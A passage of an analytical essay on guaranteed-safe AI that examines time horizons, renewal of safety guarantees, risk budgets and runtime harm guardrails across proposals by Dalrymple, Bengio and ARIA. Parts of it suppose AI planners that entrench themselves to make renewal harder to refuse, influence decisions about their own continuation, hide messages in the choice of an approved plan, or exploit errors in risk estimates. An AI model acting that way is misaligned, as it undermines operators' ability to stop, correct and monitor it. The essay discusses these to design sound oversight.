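The verifier's figure assumes that the world model is correct, and every renewal may rely on the same faulty model. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple way to include this doubt. Let q_L be the claimed limit on the chance of an accident per use, p_L the probability that the claim is right, and q_H the highest plausible chance of an accident if it is wrong. The probability of an accident at the next use is then at most

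> p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

In the example, the claimed risk is one in a billion, assessors are 99 per cent sure of the claim, and the worst-case risk is one in a thousand. The resulting risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt, so proving an even lower q_L would make practically no difference. Looking for errors in the model would be more useful.

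If each use is a one-hour window and the same doubt applies all year, an operator could calculate the yearly risk in three ways:

| Method | Chance of an accident in a year |
|---|---|
| Add up the claimed risk for every hour | 0.0009% |
| Add up the bound of one in 100,000 for every hour | 8.8% |
| Assume a 1% chance that the model is wrong all year | 1.0% |

Adding up the claimed risks ignores the doubt about the model, while adding up the larger bound counts that doubt 8,760 times, once for each hour of the year. The third method is right here, because an accident within the year is almost certain if the model is wrong and very unlikely if it is right. Renewing the guarantee every hour against the same model doesn't reduce the 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. If 1,000 stations use the model, there is a 1 per cent chance that nearly all of them will have an accident within the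 year.

Expensive verification has missed serious faults before. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, note that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

### What a safe record adds

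A record without accidents is evidence that the claim was right, but this evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose assessors are 80 per cent sure that the risk is at most one in 100,000 per use. According to Bishop and colleagues, the assessors need 1,000 uses without an accident before they can rely on a limit ten times higher, one in 10,000.

The 2022 paper calculates the *confidence horizon*, which is how much further operation a safe record supports. If assessors start out 90 per cent sure that a vehicle's design can never cause an accident, and the vehicle then drives some distance without one, there is at least a 94 per cent chance that it will drive a further five times that distance without an accident. This result holds however likely accidents are if the design does have a fault.

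The horizon is measured in total operating time across all copies, so running more copies uses it up faster. If one copy of a planner has run safely for a month, the same calculation supports five more copy-months of work. Ten copies would use that up in half a month. An operator who wants to expand should therefore add copies gradually, as Bishop and colleagues recommend for fleets of vehicles.

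The calculation also assumes that the chance of an accident is the same at each use. A bearing that wears out, a job scheduled for day 90, or a planner that waits for a better opportunity breaks this assumption, because the early record is clean whether or not the harm is coming. If the planner is updated, the existing record covers only the old version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that carry evidence across an update, but they rely on further assumptions, for example that the update is an improvement.

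### Dividing a risk budget

Operators can set a total risk for the whole deployment and divide it equally among the windows. If the total is 0.001 for a year, each one-hour window gets about 1.14 in ten million. They can instead track how much risk has been used and divide what is left among the remaining windows. If one hour of difficult maintenance uses 0.0001, the remaining 8,759 hours share 0.0009, or about 1.03 in ten million each.

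*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers both methods for an AI system that only makes predictions. A guardrail withholds any prediction that would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Many predictions that pass could still add up to a large effect, so the designers must show how the individual increases combine before they can divide a total risk allowance among the predictions.

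If the operators reset the risk budget every year, it no longer limits the total risk. A risk of 0.001 a year comes to about 9.5 per cent over a century. A fixed total can cover unlimited time only if each window's share shrinks, for example by half each time. With a total of 0.001, the twentieth window would then be allowed a risk of about one in a billion, and few world models could support a guarantee that strict.

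### Two levels of renewal in the Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture is a plan for using powerful AI under formal guarantees. AI services help people write a formal model of the world and a list of harms to avoid, and a verifier checks a top-level policy against both. Once deployed, the top-level agent delegates narrow tasks, such as writing a program or moving a robot arm, to subordinate agents.

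The plan sets time limits at both levels. A top-level agent runs for days, after which human operators decide whether to redeploy it. Subordinate agents have much shorter limits, and the top-level agent renews them automatically. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie) gives the examples of a week for the top-level agent and a minute for subordinate agents. A subordinate agent's reward turns negative if it runs past its limit, as with the shutdown timer described earlier.

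At these limits, a task that runs all week needs about 10,000 automatic renewals for each human decision. If the top-level agent is wrong about the state of the world, it can repeat the same mistake at every renewal. The short limits still prevent a subordinate agent from continuing unnoticed, but they provide little independent checking.

Dalrymple's condition for scheduled pauses of this kind is that training must not credit an agent for what its successor gains after the pause. Otherwise, the agent could learn to influence the decision about whether to continue.

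An early draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, allowed a much longer limit. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, suggested that the founding coalition might limit the top-level policy to "some number of decades", to balance the harm of locking in some arrangements for that long against the time needed to solve a more ambitious form of AI alignment. In 2024 he added a note that the draft was largely outdated.

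Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple is optimistic about finding specifications that ensure safety for a few weeks, but they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Weekly renewal doesn't remove this risk by itself, because people could approve the same specification about 520 times in a row and end up using it for ten years when it was meant for a few weeks.

### Pressure to renew

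The procedure works only if the operators are willing to refuse renewal. Suppose they renew when the expected damage from the next window is less than the cost of stopping. If an accident would cost $100 million and stopping costs $100,000, they refuse if the risk of an accident is above 0.1 per cent. A year later, the staff who could run the station by hand have left, and stopping costs $5 million. Under the same rule, they now renew at any risk below 5 per cent, although nobody has decided to accept more risk.

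A planner can unintentionally make renewal harder to refuse. Replacing hand-operated valves with motorised ones may save an hour of pumping but remove the staff's only way to run the station without the planner. A planner that benefits from renewal has a further reason to make such changes. This argument rests on incentives rather than recorded events, but operators can guard against the risk with little effort. They can have the staff run the station without the planner for one day in each window, and require that a handover within three days still be possible at the end of every plan.

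Commercial pressure on those who approve new systems is better documented. Bishop and colleagues write that investment and political interest in self-driving vehicles have created "intense pressure to authorise their operation". Regulators also often have to approve systems whose reliability they can't measure. Civil aviation rules require a chance of catastrophic failure of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would take over 100,000 years to fly a billion hours. For design faults, Western aviation regulators therefore accept evidence that developers followed good practices. The UK's nuclear regulator also asks for independent evidence, including statistical tests. Those who renew a planner's guarantee could likewise require evidence from someone other than the planner's developer.

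Reviewers may also start to approve renewals by habit. If 1 weekly renewal in 500 has a serious hidden fault, a reviewer will see a faulty one about every ten years, and a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.8 per cent of the time. An operator can test whether reviewers are still checking by mixing in applications with known faults. If the reviewers catch only 12 of 20, they probably miss around 40 per cent of similar real faults, and perhaps more of the kinds that nobody thought to plant.

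The default also determines what happens when a reviewer fails to act because they are tired or absent. The planner stops if its permission expires unless somebody renews it, but keeps running if permission continues until somebody objects.

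## Judging the guaranteed-safe AI proposals on their time horizons

Proposals for *guaranteed-safe AI* would apply formal guarantees to systems with much wider powers than a pumping station's planner. Dalrymple and colleagues introduced the name in 2024 for designs in which a verifier uses a world model to predict the effects of an AI system's actions and checks them against a safety specification. The verifier must return a quantitative result, such as a proof that no violation can occur in the model or an upper limit on the probability of one.

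"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide. The verifier's scale runs from 0 to 10, where informal testing scores 1 and a proof short enough for people to read scores 10. None of the scales measures the period a guarantee covers.

### All future effects and a finite window

By definition, the world model in such a design should cover "all potential future effects" of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification. But Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest the limited deployments described in the previous section, partly because outputs with a shorter horizon are easier to verify. Whether this suggestion is compatible with the definition depends on how far into the future the specification covers harm.

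The proposals' formal definition sets no time horizon, so whoever writes the specification chooses one. A policy chooses actions based on the whole history of earlier observations and actions. The world model gives the possible results of one action in one state, and anyone can apply it for any number of steps. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates that number.

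Suppose the pumping planner has a 30-day deployment and proposes to skip the bearing service, so that the pump will seize on day 40. The definition allows at least three specifications:

| Harm that counts | What somebody must model | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Harm up to day 30 | The station for 30 days | Pass |
| Harm at any time | The station for 30 days under the planner, then under its staff for as long as harm could follow | Reject |
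| Harm up to day 30, or an end state that the staff can't keep safe | The station for 30 days, plus the staff's routine | Reject |

The requirement to model all relevant effects is easy to meet if harm counts only up to day 30, because nothing later is relevant. If harm counts whenever it occurs, the model must also cover later effects, and a short deployment limits only how long the planner acts. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that designs geoengineering to stabilise the climate. Ending its deployment after a month would not shorten the climate forecast that the verifier needs.

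The last specification uses a terminal condition, which makes the two ideas compatible without requiring a forecast for each new plan. Dalrymple and colleagues come close to this when they ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state, but their (1 − ε)ⁿ bound, discussed earlier, is for a specification that stops at step n.

A judge can remove the ambiguity by asking the developer to verify a combined policy. A policy can depend on the whole history, so "the planner for 30 days, then the staff's routine" counts as a single policy, and the verifier can check it against a specification that has no end date.

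The paper's suggested definition of harm needs a date too. Under this definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a chosen default and some alternative would have led to a better one. The outcome is a variable in the model, so somebody has to decide when to read its value. The pump is running on day 30 but not on day 40, so the choice of date can change whether an event counts as harmful.

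### A time limit as protection against lock-in

In an online discussion of the framework, a reader worried that a system required to be safe under many possible specifications at once might do nothing, or might lock the world into whichever path looked least harmful. A defender thought doing nothing was the more likely failure, but offered two protections against lock-in.

One proposal was to penalize a planner for fixing more about the future than its goal requires. The penalty compares the outcomes of the planner's actions with those in futures where the goal happens to be met anyway. The reader objected that people want many facts beyond the goal to stay fixed, because no specification lists everything they care about.

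The other protection, meant as a fail-safe, was a *time-bounded utility function*, which assigns no value to anything after a set date. The reader asked whether using one would also remove any guarantee that outcomes after that date are acceptable.

A longer safety horizon would give the planner a reason to keep control for longer if the same function both motivated the planner and defined safety. But a designer can set different time limits for the planner's score and the safety specification. The pumping planner's score can cover only the first 30 days, while the specification still counts a pump that seizes on day 40. The planner then has no reason of its own to keep control after day 30, and the verifier still rejects a plan that skips the pump's service.

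A time-bounded utility function also doesn't rule out lock-in as a side effect. A planner that values nothing after day 30 may sign a 50-year water contract because the supplier offers a discount this month. Only a specification that covers the contract's later effects would stop the planner from signing.

### Whether recoverability makes short windows enough

Supporters of the framework accept that nobody knows how far ahead a verifier could check a capable planner. They argue that even short periods would be useful, because the verifier can check recoverability instead of safety. In black-box Simplex, for instance, the planner is allowed to act as long as the backup can still rescue the system, so the verifier may need to follow the planner for only about two steps.

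This is right about the planner, but the world model must also be accurate throughout the recovery, such as the car's 4 seconds of braking, and for the state that follows.

Supporters list supply chains as a good use of the framework. Suppose a planner orders medicine for a hospital that uses one box a day. Deliveries take 30 days, and the backup orders one box every day. If nothing is on order, the backup can prevent a shortage only if there are at least 30 boxes in stock. Once the verifier has this rule, it needs to check only one day ahead. With 30 boxes left and none on order, it rejects a plan to order nothing today.

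The rule itself depends on the next 30 days. If deliveries take 45 days, the hospital can pass every daily check and still go 15 days without medicine. Short windows are enough here only because somebody already knows the delivery time and the daily use.

Nobody has a comparable rule for a planner that negotiates, publishes or gives advice. To check recoverability, the verifier would need to know which promises the staff could withdraw and which false beliefs they could correct in time. The argument assumes this problem is already solved, but it is as hard as predicting the later harm directly.

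### What the critics dispute

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that the guaranteed-safe AI framework can deliver strong guarantees about the real world. One common criticism is that the world is too complicated to model precisely enough. Supporters reply that a model can be imprecise as long as everything in it is true. For example, a model that includes only a temperature limit of 50 degrees can support a proof that a part with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt.

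Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI apply the same idea to screening DNA orders for dangerous viruses. Critics say that predicting how harmful a virus would be requires simulating a whole human body. Supporters would instead check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refuse the order if one could. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies. The check covers only the ordered sequence, so if the virus could copy itself in another species and mutate, the proof would have to cover its descendants too.

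The method is harder to apply to people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model include every way a person might behave, and that the verifier check the plan against all of them. But if the model allows the pumping station's staff to do anything, including never servicing the pump again, no plan can pass. The designer must assume the staff will do certain things after day 30, and the guarantee fails if they don't.

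Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but advanced AI in general to argue that they are necessary. He would like to see a working demonstration. Supporters agree that the framework doesn't suit chatbots or tasks that depend on what particular individuals do, but they expect many narrow applications, such as running electrical grids, to add up to something large. Narrowing the scope this way answers the objection about feasibility, but it leaves out the planners whose later harms are hardest to predict.

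He also remarks that anyone who believed in the guarantee would have no reason to monitor the system during operation. This goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong.

A planner could also hide messages in the details of a plan that passes. With 1,024 acceptable plans, its choice could convey 10 bits. Supporters propose that the verifier also prove that no other plan would meet the requirements, so that the planner could only hand over the plan or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. But the only plan that meets a 30-day specification could still leave the bearing unserviced.

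### Harm bounds calculated during operation

A guardrail can also estimate the risk of each action just before the AI system takes it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the guardrail uses the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk.

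In practice there are too many theories to treat equally, so the guardrail weighs them by how well they fit the data:

1. It starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as observations arrive.
2. It ranks the theories from most to least probable.
3. It keeps each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it.
4. It calculates the risk of the proposed action under every theory it has kept, and rejects the action if the highest figure is above a limit.

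If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never discarded. The highest risk estimate is then at least the true risk at every decision, however long the system runs.

Each figure covers only the harm that the designer attributes to one action, even though the guarantee sounds as if it holds for all time. In the paper's worked example, that is harm in the next state. If the car from the earlier sections keeps driving towards the wall at the same speed and such a guardrail checks it every half second, the guardrail detects no harm until 1.5 seconds after the point of no return.

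Bengio and colleagues let designers define harm in other ways. A designer could count as harm any state from which the car can no longer stop, and the guardrail would then reject the plan in time. This requires knowing which states are recoverable, as in black-box Simplex.

Small risks also add up over repeated choices. In their experiment, an agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times, and the run ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10 per cent per choice. If every choice carried that risk, the chance of an explosion over 25 choices would be about 93 per cent. Keeping the total risk to 10 per cent would require a limit of about 0.4 per cent per choice.

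Using the highest risk does help with hidden state. If no reading reflects the pump's wear, the theories "the pump will keep running" and "the pump will seize on day 40" fit the data equally well until day 40. A clean record can't rule out the second theory, so a cautious guardrail keeps it. However, the experiment starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, so with δ = 0.01, α must be below about 0.00001. At very low values of α, the guardrail rejected almost every action.

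In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio expects more computing power to improve estimates of the probability of harm, but it would not extend the period they cover. He also lists as an open question how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses the motives of the system that makes the estimate. Its training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so training gives it no direct reason to steer events. The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

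> probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both R and C are small, but it describes parts of the training process only as requirements, so neither is a measured value.

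The theorem applies to harmful events that would take many coordinated errors or very large ones. An event's definition can include a date long after deployment, so the result can cover harms after the verified window. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, such as failing to foresee that a bearing will wear out. It also concerns only the predictor's motives, so an agent whose actions the predictor checks may still search for plans whose harm the predictor underestimates.

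### What remains of ARIA's gatekeeper plan

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has run a programme on these ideas since mid-2024. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies its outputs first.

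Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons for changing the plan. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers also began to look less likely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

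The change makes the time horizon easier to handle in one respect, because a proof about a program often uses an invariant and so covers every run, however long. Ammann cites a programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. But proving a kernel correct doesn't limit what a planner running on it does to the outside world.

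The gatekeeper idea remains in one type of application, in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller run a physical process and engineers certify all three together. The backup controller takes over when the main controller stops. The thesis sets no deployment period or renewal rule, so each project would have to set its own.

The table compares the proposals on the questions that matter for harm after the window:

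| | Dalrymple and colleagues | Recoverability check | Bengio and colleagues | *Safety from Honesty* | Ammann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Finite or unlimited | About two steps of the planner, plus the recovery | Next state in the worked example | Set by the definition of harm | Not fixed |
| End condition | Suggested by the safe mode, but not defined | The backup can still recover | Only if harm includes losing the ability to recover | Only if the definition of harm includes one | Left to each project |
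| Backup | Required | Required at every step | Rejects actions, and ends the run if none passes | Withholds the answer and can trigger a fallback | Certified with the controller and monitor |
| Renewal | Verify again, or stop | At every step | New estimate for each action | New check for each answer | No rule |
| Hidden state | The model must cover whatever is relevant | The recovery model must include it | Keeps plausible theories that disagree about it | Can estimate unobserved facts, but may miss what it can't put into words | Monitoring for unexpected readings |
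| Planner's motive | Relies on the verifier instead | Relies on the verifier instead | The agent may exploit errors in the estimate | Covers the predictor, not the agent it checks | Relies on checking the AI's work |
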